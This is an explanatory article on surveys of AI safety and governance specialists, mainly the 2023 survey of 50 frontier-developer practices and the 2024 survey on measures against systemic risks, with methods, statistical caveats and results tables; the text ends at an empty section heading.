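# Surveys of AI safety and governance specialists on practices and priorities

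## What is a specialist survey and how does one work?

A specialist survey in AI safety and governance is a questionnaire for people whose job is to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence or to work out rules for it. A survey usually has between 50 and 300 respondents, who work at universities, think tanks, nonprofits, government bodies and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models). Researchers run these surveys to learn what specialists think frontier developers should do (such as letting outsiders test a model before its release), which safety measures they think would reduce harm, and which research topics or policy goals they think should come first when money and people are short.

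Researchers surveyed specialists because there was no outcome evidence for most safety practices, such as records showing whether developers with a chief risk officer have fewer accidents than those without one. In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, polled specialists on 50 possible practices because best practices had not yet emerged. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and "AGI labs" is their term for frontier developers. In their simple account of how rules develop, companies try out practices, some of these become best practices, standards bodies write them down, and legislators make them binding. They designed the survey mainly to help with the second step, establishing best practices.

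Later teams gave similar reasons. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) noted that researchers had proposed many safety frameworks without systematically assessing whether the measures in them work. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which directions in technical research reduce risk most per extra dollar. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) turned to expert judgement because data on many AI risks are scarce and the field changes quickly.

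These surveys use specialists' judgement in place of measurement. An answer is direct evidence of what an informed person believed on a certain date. It is evidence of what works only to the extent that the person had good reasons for the belief, and most of these surveys record few of those reasons.

### Who gets asked

Every survey starts from a sampling frame, the list of people it draws respondents from. Making this list is fairly mechanical for a large profession with a public record of its members. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of 524 machine learning researchers, sampled people who had published at the top conferences. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers.

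AI safety and governance has no comparable directory, and people disagree about who belongs in the field, so researchers build the sampling frame by hand. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues chose sectors, then organisations within each sector, then individuals within each organisation, and then added some experts from outside those organisations. They judged expertise by proxies such as publications and role. The result is a purposive sample, meaning that the researchers choose respondents for what they know rather than at random.

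Other teams recruited respondents differently. O'Brien and colleagues invited researchers who had written key papers in each research area they wanted rated, and sent 45 more invitations when some areas had too few responses. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) covered thresholds, which are points fixed in advance above which a developer must take further safety measures. The team invited 268 members of an existing expert network at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Saeri and colleagues let people nominate themselves through a public form, then screened everyone for at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions.

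Researchers sample this way because few people have thought hard about how an outside auditor should get access to an unreleased model, and randomly chosen programmers would mostly guess. The drawback is that the list depends partly on whom the researchers know. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that their sampling frame was probably biased towards experts they already knew.

The response rate is the share of invited people who reply. It was 55% (51 of 92) in the 2023 survey and about 10% (53 of 515) for O'Brien and colleagues. A low rate does not bias the results if the people who don't reply think like those who do, but researchers usually can't check this. Uuk and colleagues could at least compare the makeup of the people they invited with that of the people who replied. People from industry made up 17.2% of the first group but only 7.9% of the second, or six people. They also suspected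 that the specialists most worried about AI were the most likely to reply. When people can join a survey without a direct invitation, the response rate is hard to calculate. Saeri and colleagues, for example, could track invitations for only two of their four recruitment channels.

### Why there is no margin of error for "all experts"

Newspaper polls come with a margin of error, which measures how much a result would probably change with a different random sample from the same population. For a percentage *p* among *n* respondents, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 88% of 51 people agree with a statement, the margin is about 9 percentage points either way.

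The formula assumes a random sample, in which every member of the population had a known chance of selection. In a purposive sample, most members had no chance, and nobody knows how their views differ from those of the people on the list. Schuett and colleagues nonetheless printed 95% confidence intervals around their averages. Those intervals reflect the small sample of 51, but they do not give a range that probably contains the opinion of AI safety experts at large. Inviting 500 people through the same networks would have narrowed the intervals but could have left the bias unchanged.

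Nonresponse also adds uncertainty. Suppose 45 of the 51 respondents agree with a practice. If none of the 41 people who didn't respond would have agreed, support among all 92 is 49%. If all of them would have agreed, it is 93%. Neither extreme is likely, but the 51 answers can't establish where support falls between them. With 53 replies to 515 invitations, this calculation gives almost no information, because even if all 53 agreed, support among everyone invited could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

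The answers still have some value, because in a small field a hand-made list can include many of the people who matter. Schuett and colleagues argued that theirs did. The thresholds team cited its small sample and only described the answers it got, and Uuk and colleagues said that their sampling limits generalisation to the whole expert population. A figure such as 88% in any of these surveys is therefore best read as a share of respondents rather than of all experts.

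### How answers become numbers

Most of the questionnaires use a Likert scale. Respondents read a statement and choose one of a set of ordered answers, normally five, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers score these answers from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement, with 0 for neutral. Mean agreement is the average score, and total agreement is the share of respondents who somewhat or strongly agree.

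Suppose 30 of 51 respondents strongly agree with a statement, 15 somewhat agree, 4 are neutral and 2 somewhat disagree. Their scores add up to 30 × 2 + 15 × 1 + 4 × 0 + 2 × (−1) = 73, so mean agreement is 73/51 = 1.43. Total agreement is (30 + 15)/51, or 88%.

Quite different sets of answers can produce the same 1.43. In the table below, the first group is the one just described. Everyone in the second group agrees, though most only mildly. The third has a large enthusiastic majority and six people who are strongly opposed.

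| | First group | Mild group | Split group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree (2) | 30 | 22 | 43 |
| Somewhat agree (1) | 15 | 29 | 0 |
| Neutral (0) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Somewhat disagree (−1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Strongly disagree (−2) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Mean agreement | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Total agreement | 88% | 100% | 84% |
| Standard deviation | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.35 |

The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around their mean, shows the difference, as does a chart of all the answers. A mean as high as 1.43 limits the split, since at most 9 of the 51 people could disagree. A mean nearer the middle of the scale can be very misleading. If 24 people strongly agree and 27 somewhat disagree, mean agreement is 21/51 = 0.41, which is positive even though most of the group disagrees with the statement.

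The average treats the step from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" as equal to the step from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree", though respondents never said the steps were equal. At least in the 2023 survey, it also leaves out people who answered "I don't know", so a practice that many respondents did not understand can still have a high average among those who did.

A single result can also be based on far fewer people than the survey's total number of respondents. All 98 statements in the thresholds survey were optional; about 160 people rated the first few and about 113 the last few. The difference is larger in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, who listed 105 research areas and encouraged respondents to rate only those they knew. The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, about five per area, and several of the highest-ranked areas received only three or four. The team excluded areas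 with two or fewer ratings from the quantitative analysis and called the remaining results "directional".

### Four ways to put the question

The wording of a question determines what its answers can show. Most commonly, respondents rate their agreement with a statement. In 2023, respondents said how far they agreed that developers should commission third-party model audits (assessments by an organisation independent of the developer) before deploying powerful models. They could agree with this and the other 49 practices without having to choose between them, so the answers may bunch near the top of the scale. The think tank Rethink Priorities used a similar format in late 2022 for its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, asking people how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals. It defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe"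 and less specific than a particular project.

Ratings of effectiveness often use the same agree-or-disagree scale, but respondents are rating a different claim. Uuk and colleagues asked whether third-party audits *would reduce* each of four kinds of large-scale harm. Someone may think audits are effective but oppose requiring them because of the expense, or expect little from them but favour them because they do no damage. Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator was watching, so the ratings describe how well measures would work under these favourable conditions. O'Brien and colleagues partly addressed costs. They asked whether solving a research area's core problems would significantly reduce severe harm, and separately whether spending about $10 million over two years would bring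 measurable progress.

Limiting how many items respondents can pick forces them to leave some out. After the ratings, Uuk and colleagues had each expert pick the ten most effective of 27 measures. Random picking would put each measure on about 37% of the lists, which gives the results a baseline that agreement ratings lack. However, the picks show only which measures experts prefer to others, not how effective they think each one is. A measure that every expert considered excellent but ranked eleventh would appear on none of the lists.

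Probability questions ask how likely something is. In an early example, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, apc and Schuett, 2021), researchers divided probability among five ways an AI catastrophe might come about, plus "other". Saeri and colleagues asked respondents to spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. Respondents did this once assuming that current practice continues and once assuming pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. They could show uncertainty by spreading their points, which a single tick on a five-point scale does not allow. Saeri and colleagues stressed, however, that the averages are summaries of belief. Nobody has calibrated them against how often such harms occur.

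Some researchers mix the forms. In the February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, respondents gave a probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, chose up to three of 14 sub-fields, and rated the resources each risk should get on a scale from "much less" to "much more". The scale could be read in two ways, and one commenter suspected that some respondents had voted to expand nearly everything while others had divided up a fixed budget.

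The table lists the main designs by the year in which respondents answered. For Saeri and colleagues, the number invited covers only the two channels they could track, which produced 163 of the 272 participants. The 59 answers from 2026 are those that respondents agreed to have published.

| Survey | Year | Who was asked | Invited | Answered | Question form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | 2020 | Safety and governance researchers | 135 | 75 | Probability |
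| Rethink Priorities | 2022 | People versed in AI governance with a long-term focus | 229 | 107 | Support for funding; probability |
| Schuett and colleagues (2023) | 2023 | Experts from developers, academia and civil society | 92 | 51 | Agreement |
| Uuk and colleagues | 2024 | Experts in AI safety and in four other risk areas | 303 | 76 | Effectiveness; choice of 10 from 27 |
| Schuett and colleagues (2025) | 2024 | OECD expert network and other AI researchers | 379 | 166 | Agreement |
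| O'Brien and colleagues | 2024–25 | Mainly authors of technical safety and security papers | 515 | 53 | Agreement on importance and tractability |
| Saeri and colleagues | 2025 | AI risk experts in 37 countries | 826 (tracked) | 272 | Probability; ratings; choice of 3 from 24 |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders* | 2026 | Attendees of a summit on existential risk | – | 59 | Probability; more or less; choice of up to 3 from 14 |

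## Which safety practices did specialists endorse in 2023?

In 2023, Schuett and fellow researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked 51 specialists about 50 practices that frontier developers could adopt. A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 practices. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed. The mean score across the whole list was 1.39, on a scale where 1 is "somewhat agree" and 2 is "strongly agree".

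### How the team ran the survey

The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, and 51 of the 92 people invited responded. Respondents gave their names in a separate questionnaire so that nobody could match a person to a set of answers. Anonymity mattered because 25 of them worked at frontier developers and were rating what their employers should do.

The "AGI labs" in the statements included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The team also counted Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research.

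Schuett and colleagues drew the statements from individual developers' existing practices, developers' stated plans, proposals in the research literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already assessed risks before deploying models, and OpenAI had announced plans for third-party model audits. Respondents who worked for developers were therefore partly rating their own employers' practices, a concern one evaluator raised in *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*.

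Respondents had to answer 30 of the 50 statements, and between 36 and 39 people answered each of the 20 optional ones. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all 50, so the answers are quick reactions to short sentences. The team also didn't say when developers should adopt each practice. Some respondents may have read "should" to mean now and others to mean when AGI gets close, so two people who strongly agreed with a practice may have wanted it adopted years apart.

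The sampling frame favoured people with a track record in AGI safety and governance. Schuett and colleagues suggested that later surveys add safety engineers, people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and early-career researchers.

### Seven practices at 98%

For seven practices, 50 of the 51 respondents agreed:

- assessing a model's risks before deployment
- dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm
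- third-party model audits
- safety restrictions on who can use a model and how
- red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release
- monitoring deployed systems and their uses
- reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it

The one remaining response for each practice varied. It was neutral on risk assessment and safety restrictions, and "I don't know" on dangerous capability evaluations. It expressed some disagreement with third-party audits and monitoring, and strong disagreement with red teaming and reviewing research before publication.

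The practices differed more in how strongly respondents supported them than in how many did. For example, 47 people strongly agreed with risk assessment before deployment, and 38 strongly agreed with reviewing research. The order of the top few practices means little, because their averages range only from 1.90 to 1.75. With 51 respondents, a few people moving from "strongly" to "somewhat" would change the order. Answers were so close to the top of the scale that the practices can barely be distinguished, which is known as a ceiling effect.

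Only 103 of the 2,285 answers (4.5%) were "somewhat disagree" or "strongly disagree". Seven of the 50 practices, including identity checks on customers and sharing security information within the industry, drew no disagreement. More than half of respondents strongly agreed with each of 28 practices.

Schuett and colleagues also looked for factions, using a statistical method that groups people with similar answers and backgrounds. The groups overlapped too much to be useful, but because the sample was small, this is only weak evidence that no factions existed.

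### The practices by area

The table gives mean agreement for all 50 practices, grouped by area. The areas are mostly those that Schuett and colleagues used to discuss their results. Respondents did not see these groupings.

| Area | Practices and mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Development | Dangerous capability evaluations 1.88; up-to-date alignment techniques 1.75; a significant share of staff on safety 1.69; pausing training of dangerous models 1.61; containing dangerous models 1.33; tracking copies of models 1.31; gradual scaling 1.16; registering large training runs with a government body 1.06 |
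| Deployment | Safety restrictions 1.80; identity checks on customers 1.35; staged deployment 1.33; no unsafe open-sourcing 1.25; access only through an online interface 1.19; treating updates like new models 1.14; treating internal use like external release 0.97; avoiding capability jumps 0.64 |
| After deployment | Monitoring 1.75; continued evaluations 1.73; reporting safety incidents 1.72; emergency response plan 1.65 |
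| Risk management | Risk assessment before deployment 1.90; risk assessment before training 1.65; publishing risk assessment results 1.43; board risk committee 1.39; chief risk officer 1.38; internal audit 1.29; enterprise risk management 1.00 |
| External scrutiny | Third-party model audits 1.80; red teaming 1.76; more scrutiny for more capable models 1.58; bug bounties 1.50; publishing results of scrutiny 1.42; third-party governance audits 1.34; access for independent researchers 1.22; scrutiny by other developers 0.72 |
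| Security | Incident response plan 1.74; protection against espionage 1.63; sharing security information 1.49; security standards 1.48; two people for critical decisions 1.43; military-grade security 1.40 |
| Communication | Reviewing research before publication 1.69; publishing an alignment strategy 1.50; statement on governance 1.38; statement on AGI risk 1.37; avoiding hype 1.18; notifying a government body 0.90; notifying affected parties 0.89; notifying other developers 0.44 |
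| Other | Background checks on leaders and key staff 1.33 |

Respondents strongly supported checking for dangerous capabilities during development and acting on the results. The statement that developers should "pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected" scored 1.61, though nobody had settled what counts as sufficiently dangerous or what a developer should do during the pause. OpenAI had already commissioned an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, to test GPT-4 for abilities such as persuasion and long-term planning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several frontier developers have since published frameworks for evaluating and controlling their most advanced models. Registering large training runs scored lowest among the development practices. Schuett and colleagues suspected that respondents were unsure which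 government body would be appropriate, since the statement mentioned only "an appropriate state actor".

Deployment practices averaged 1.21, lower than those in most areas. Nearly everyone wanted "appropriate safety restrictions", but respondents were less enthusiastic about particular ways of restricting a model. Offering access only through an API, an online interface that lets customers send requests to a model without getting a copy of it, scored 1.19, even though the statement had the mildest wording on the list, that developers should "strongly consider" the practice. Schuett and colleagues thought such statements were too general, because the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances. Respondents were also lukewarm (0.97) about assessing a model's risks before a developer's own staff start using it, for instance to write code.

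The four practices for models already in use averaged 1.71, the highest of any area. They are monitoring how people use the model, retesting it as knowledge about it improves, reporting accidents and near misses, and rehearsing emergency responses. Schuett and colleagues found no public statements on how far developers were following the last three.

In risk management, respondents supported assessing risks much more strongly than building an organisation to manage them. A board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team independent of senior management all scored between 1.29 and 1.39. As far as the researchers could tell from public information, none of the developers had any of these in May 2023. Enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risks, scored lowest, partly because some respondents did not know what it was. Thirteen of the 51 respondents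 chose "I don't know", the most for any practice. Total agreement was 57% including those respondents and 76% (29 of 38) excluding them. The researchers acknowledged that they should have explained the term better.

External scrutiny included some of the best-supported practices and one of the least supported. Auditing how a company makes decisions was less popular (1.34) than auditing its models (1.80), perhaps because fewer people knew of the idea. Giving independent researchers access to models already on the market scored lower still (1.22).

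All six security practices scored at least 1.40. Under one of them, a developer would strengthen its security as its models became more capable, until that security matched or exceeded that of intelligence agencies. Few companies of any kind meet that standard, but 45 of 51 respondents agreed with the practice and three disagreed.

Respondents wanted developers to say more about their plans for alignment (making a model do what its developers intend), their governance and their views of the risks. Avoiding hype around new models scored 1.18, with 27 people agreeing "somewhat" and 17 "strongly". Among communication practices, the lowest scores were for telling particular people about a model before deploying it. These scores were also among the lowest in the survey.

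### The bottom of the list

| Practice | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Don't know | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify other developers before deployment | 16 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 0.44 |
| Avoid capability jumps | 21 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Let other developers' researchers scrutinise models | 23 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 0.72 |
| Notify parties a model will harm | 20 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Notify a government body before deployment | 37 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0.90 |

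Even these five practices have positive averages, and supporters outnumbered opponents on every one. Avoiding capability jumps had the survey's highest share of disagreement, at 16.2% (six of 37 people). Most people who didn't support these practices were neutral or said they didn't know. The questions about the first four practices in the table were optional, so fewer than 40 people answered each.

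Notifying other developers of an upcoming release was the only practice without majority support. Of those who answered, 42% supported it, or half (16 of 32) if "don't know" answers are excluded. Respondents were not generally opposed to developers sharing information, since 49 of 51 agreed that developers should report accidents and near misses "to appropriate state actors and other AGI labs".

Schuett and colleagues thought some respondents might have doubted that notification was feasible. If so, they argued, it might be more feasible than those respondents supposed, because OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude came out on the same day, which they considered unlikely to be a coincidence. The shared date is weak evidence, though, because two companies can settle on a date without formal notice, and one can hurry its release after hearing a rumour.

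Third-party audits of powerful models before deployment scored 1.80, while inspections by other developers scored 0.72, even though both have an outsider examine the model. This may be because a competitor could learn trade secrets or have an interest in delaying a release. The survey can't confirm this because Schuett and colleagues didn't ask respondents why they agreed or disagreed, a limitation they acknowledged.

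Answers varied most on avoiding capability jumps, the statement that developers "should not deploy models that are much more capable than any existing models". Eight people strongly agreed and two strongly disagreed. Respondents were more supportive of increasing computing power only gradually from one large training run to the next, which scored 1.16, with 41 of 51 people agreeing. The release rule is stricter in one respect, because a developer that increases computing power gradually can still end up with a model far ahead of the others, for example through better algorithms.

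Some respondents also opposed two practices higher up the list. Seven of 51 disagreed that developers should treat significant updates like new models. Seven disagreed that developers should open-source powerful models (release them for anyone to download) only if they can show it is safe. The mean for the open-sourcing statement was still 1.25 because 29 people strongly agreed.

### Did developers' staff agree more than everyone else?

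The reported average agreement scores were 1.54 for respondents from developers, 1.36 for those from civil society (think tanks and nonprofits) and 1.16 for academics. The gaps between developers and the other two groups were statistically significant. In *New Survey*, their June 2023 summary, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues wrote that the experts closest to the technology appeared to agree most. That would be striking, since the practices would constrain those experts' own employers.

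The paper's appendix, which gives each group's mean for every practice, does not support the headline finding well. Averaged across the 50 practices, the means are 1.42 for developers, 1.34 for civil society and 1.45 for academics, so academics are slightly ahead. Giving more weight to the statements that everyone had to answer would not support the headline finding either, because academics rated those higher than the optional ones.

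The significance test also has problems. Schuett and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every rating from one group with every rating from the other and counts how often the first group's rating is higher. This count, called *U*, can't exceed the number of pairs. With 25 people from developers and 13 from civil society rating 50 practices each, there are at most 1,250 × 650 = 812,500 pairs. The paper reports a *U* of 1,106,715 for this comparison, so the figure must come from different groups or a different calculation. The test also treats ratings as independent, although each person supplied up to 50 of them. Someone who tends to tick "strongly agree" would do so repeatedly, which makes a difference between groups look more certain than it is.

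The gaps on single practices are more informative, though they are uncertain as well.

| Practice | Developers | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training of dangerous models | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Notify a government body before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Register large training runs with a government body | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Internal audit team | 1.12 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
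| Access for independent researchers | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Scrutiny by other developers | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Developers' staff were less supportive than other respondents of pausing and of involving governments. They were more supportive of letting researchers from rival companies examine their models, an idea on which outsiders were close to neutral. This could reflect a preference for oversight within the industry, but the pattern has exceptions. Developers' staff gave third-party audits about the same score as everyone else, and they were more supportive than the others of publishing the results of internal risk assessments (1.65 against 1.17).

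None of these gaps was statistically significant. The groups were small, and even fewer people answered the optional statements. For single practices, the researchers used a chi-squared test, which compares how many people in each group gave each kind of answer. The test does not account for the order of the answers, so it misses some of the information in a shift from "strongly" to "somewhat" agree.

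The researchers also had to correct for running many tests. At the usual 5% level, 50 tests would produce two or three false positives on average even if the groups held identical views. The Holm-Bonferroni correction they used divides the 5% by the number of tests remaining. With one test for each of the 50 practices, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/50, or 0.1%, to count as significant.

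On pausing, the difference between developers' staff (1.36) and all others (1.91) is 0.55. The appendix gives standard errors of 0.21 and 0.06, which combine to √(0.21² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.22, so the difference is about 2.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly 1% of the time. On notifying a government body, developers' staff and academics differ by about 2.8 standard errors, a gap that chance alone would produce 0.6% of the time. These calculations are rough because the groups are so small, but both gaps would be significant at the 5% level in a single test and not at the 0.1% level. The results are compatible with a real disagreement over pausing and government notice, but 51 people are too few to establish it.

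### What respondents thought was missing

At the end of the questionnaire, respondents could name practices missing from the list. They suggested 50 more, some of them variations on the originals. Almost all the additions came from one person each, and nobody rated them.

Only two ideas, an internal review board and a merge-and-assist clause, came from two people. In 2018, OpenAI adopted such a clause, promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that was about to build AGI before it did. OpenAI has since left the promise out of its rewritten principles, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

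Several respondents wanted developers to be able to give up profit for the benefit of society, for example through their governance structure or an independent board with that mandate. Others suggested protecting whistleblowers, tracking how well models can automate AI research, publicly predicting how often harmful incidents will happen, and capping the size of models. One proposal was to build systems from several smaller models that communicate in English, so that investigators could read the logs after an accident.

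Several of the additions concern people outside the companies. Respondents proposed citizens' assemblies on how much risk is acceptable, channels for feedback from affected communities, and disclosure of training data, working conditions and environmental impact. The original 50 practices included little on these subjects apart from notifying affected parties. One respondent also suggested limiting possible harm to AI systems, in case they turn out to be sentient.

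### Obstacles raised at the workshop

On 5 May, while the survey was still open, Schuett and colleagues held a one-hour online workshop for the people they had invited to take it. Twenty-one attended, along with the seven researchers, who reminded them to fill in the questionnaire. Attendees who responded afterwards had already heard others discuss the subject, so not all the answers were independent.

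The researchers asked what stood in the way of best practices. Some obstacles made it hard to work out what the best practices were. There were no agreed criteria for a good model audit or dangerous capability evaluation, and no agreed definition of AGI. The field was changing quickly while practices take time to refine, and people disagreed about how soon AGI might arrive.

Other obstacles would remain even if everyone knew what to do. A developer might accept lower profits for more safety only if its competitors did the same. It might also believe that slowing down would let a less responsible company develop the technology first. Cooperation between developers could break antitrust law, which exists to stop competitors from colluding. This concern applies directly to notifying and inspecting one another, practices that were rated poorly. Liability was also a concern, because a company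 that discloses a risk could later have the disclosure used against it in court.

Participants wanted research on how outsiders could examine a model without learning sensitive information, how developers could monitor use while respecting privacy, and how to set and adjust thresholds, such as those for the computing power used in a training run. Enforcement was a central theme. Some participants proposed a third party that could voice concerns more freely and would check whether developers followed the agreed practices. Others wanted outside pressure on developers, through binding regulation or greater public awareness.

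## Which measures do experts expect to reduce systemic risks?

In August 2024, Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts whether 27 safety measures would reduce four kinds of large-scale harm. Agreement ranged from 91% for reporting safety incidents to 16% for protecting democracy by making models "unlearn" dangerous abilities. Agreement varied far more than in the 2023 survey, where respondents said what developers *should* do and on average 85% agreed with a practice.

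The four harms come from the EU AI Act, which uses "systemic risk" for a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. A model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B were likely examples at the time. The team sorted the Act's risks into four categories: disruption of critical sectors (for example by cyberattack); damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and other serious threats to public health; and harmful bias and discrimination. Loss of control over an AI system was not a separate category.

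### From 37 measures to 27

The team collected measures from academic papers, industry reports and policy documents. It favoured those that had a plausible link to systemic risk, had worked in related settings, or had already been recommended by experts. In June 2024, 15 attendees of a Center for Human-Compatible AI conference in California rated the effectiveness of the 37 measures on an early list. The team used their ratings and a workshop at the conference to cut the list to 27.

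This screening removed weak candidates before the main survey, so ratings were likely to be fairly high. Uuk and colleagues also cite the earlier survey's 2023 paper as a source for 15 of the 27 measures, and Noemi Dreksler worked on both studies. Similar results from the two surveys are therefore less independent than they look.

Of the 303 people invited, 76 completed the questionnaire. Another 29 started it but didn't finish, and the team excluded their answers. The 76 comprised 29 experts in AI safety, 14 in discrimination, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in CBRN risks and 8 in critical infrastructure. Everyone could rate every measure against all four risks, and the published percentages pool answers from all the experts. The 87% who agreed that audits would reduce CBRN risk were 66 people, at most 12 of whom specialise in it.

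### Assuming that each measure works as intended

Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to picture each measure as a legal duty that developers carried out well under the eye of a capable regulator. Someone rating third-party audits would therefore picture skilled auditors with proper access, a developer that could not refuse them and a regulator that acted on the findings. These assumptions are sensible for a lawmaker deciding what to require, because they separate the value of a measure from the quality of its enforcement. But they leave out evasion, poor auditors and overstretched regulators, which are common reasons for rules to fail. Several participants objected that effectiveness depended on the assumed conditions, which were large "ifs". The team accepted that the survey may have overestimated the practical impact of some measures.

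The instruction may also have changed the order of the measures, because it helps most with measures that tend to fail through weak enforcement. Incident reporting is an example, since companies have reasons to keep quiet about accidents. Unlearning benefits less, because the technique may fail even when a company applies it diligently. This could explain some of the lead that reporting and audits have over technical fixes.

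Saeri and colleagues later used a more modest assumption, that governments and organisations make pragmatic efforts to reduce risk. Even under this assumption, the experts they surveyed judged five of 24 risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years.

### The ratings

The table shows the percentage of all 76 experts who somewhat or strongly agreed that a measure would reduce each risk. The total includes experts who answered "I don't know" or "not feasible", which lowers the percentages. The last column shows the percentage who chose the measure as one of the ten most effective.

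| Measure | Critical sectors | Democracy | CBRN | Bias | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party model audits | 79 | 62 | 87 | 79 | 64 |
| Incident reporting and security information sharing | 91 | 72 | 91 | 70 | 55 |
| Whistleblower protection | 72 | 66 | 75 | 70 | 54 |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 82 | 70 | 86 | 78 | 53 |
| Risk-focused governance (such as a chief risk officer) | 74 | 59 | 79 | 63 | 49 |
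| Prohibiting high-stakes uses | 61 | 46 | 55 | 41 | 46 |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | 72 | 51 | 78 | 54 | 45 |
| Outside assessment of a developer's testing | 79 | 63 | 83 | 74 | 45 |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 68 | 51 | 84 | 66 | 42 |
| Advanced information security | 63 | 49 | 66 | 36 | 41 |
| Staged deployment | 59 | 51 | 62 | 58 | 41 |
| Significant share of staff and computing power on safety | 71 | 62 | 79 | 70 | 41 |
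| Restricting risky capabilities | 72 | 49 | 75 | 33 | 41 |
| Advanced access for vetted researchers | 75 | 66 | 82 | 80 | 39 |
| Basic access for vetted researchers | 71 | 68 | 72 | 76 | 36 |
| Risk assessment before development | 61 | 55 | 66 | 53 | 34 |
| Robustness to attacks such as jailbreaks | 64 | 45 | 68 | 54 | 33 |
| Data curation | 51 | 41 | 71 | 66 | 33 |
| Bug bounties | 57 | 41 | 64 | 58 | 32 |
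| Transparent governance | 67 | 61 | 67 | 61 | 32 |
| Sharing safety cases | 67 | 50 | 67 | 62 | 30 |
| Identity checks on customers | 62 | 53 | 70 | 39 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning restrictions | 46 | 51 | 61 | 53 | 24 |
| Registering large training runs | 42 | 32 | 46 | 34 | 18 |
| Harmlessness training | 37 | 37 | 46 | 51 | 17 |
| Safety drills | 64 | 43 | 63 | 34 | 16 |
| Unlearning | 37 | 16 | 50 | 26 | 9 |

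Incident reporting had the highest agreement on three of the four risks, with a range of 70–91%. Under this measure, developers would disclose accidents, near misses and cyber threats to selected governments and other stakeholders. Risk assessment before deployment followed at 70–86%, then third-party audits at 62–87%. Whistleblower protection had a narrower range, 66–75%, perhaps because employees can report concerns about any kind of harm.

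Uuk and colleagues single out reporting, audits and risk assessment before deployment because each had over 60% agreement on all four risks and appeared on over 40% of the top-ten lists. Whistleblower protection, outside assessment of a developer's testing, and devoting a significant share of resources to safety also met both thresholds.

Harmlessness training, which uses methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback to stop a model from behaving unsafely, was near the low end. Leading developers already rely on it, yet no more than 51% of respondents expected it to reduce any given risk. Unlearning scored even lower on democratic processes and bias, though 25% to 30% of respondents answered "I don't know" about it, depending on the risk. Excluding those answers raises agreement that unlearning would reduce CBRN risks from 50% to 67% (38 of 57).

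The rating for safety cases is hard to interpret. Most specialists understand a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. However, the paper's list of measures describes both "sharing safety cases" and "transparent governance structures" as telling a regulator how a developer makes high-stakes decisions. If respondents saw that description, they were not rating safety cases in the usual sense.

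### Measures that suit one risk and not another

Average agreement across the 27 measures was 70% for CBRN risks, 65% for critical sectors, 57% for bias and 52% for democratic processes. The experts apparently thought developers could do more about weapons and cyberattacks than about elections.

Three quarters of respondents expected restrictions on risky capabilities, such as a model's ability to browse the web or carry out long tasks on its own, to reduce CBRN risk, but only a third expected them to reduce bias. This is the widest gap for any measure, though safety drills, identity checks and information security have similar ones. These measures all help against an attacker or a sudden emergency, but a model can discriminate even when an authorised customer uses it as intended. In their comments, respondents called drills useful for acute risks but hard to design for slow ones.

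For bias, the best-rated measure was advanced access for vetted researchers (80%), which could let outsiders inspect a model's internals or training data. Data curation scored well on bias (66%) and CBRN (71%) but not on democratic processes (41%). A developer can remove biological weapons research or offensive text from the training data, but it is less obvious what to remove to protect an election. Filtering also scored higher on CBRN (84%) than on democratic processes (51%). It can block what looks like a virus's genome, but a misleading political message may look like any other text.

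### Choosing ten measures

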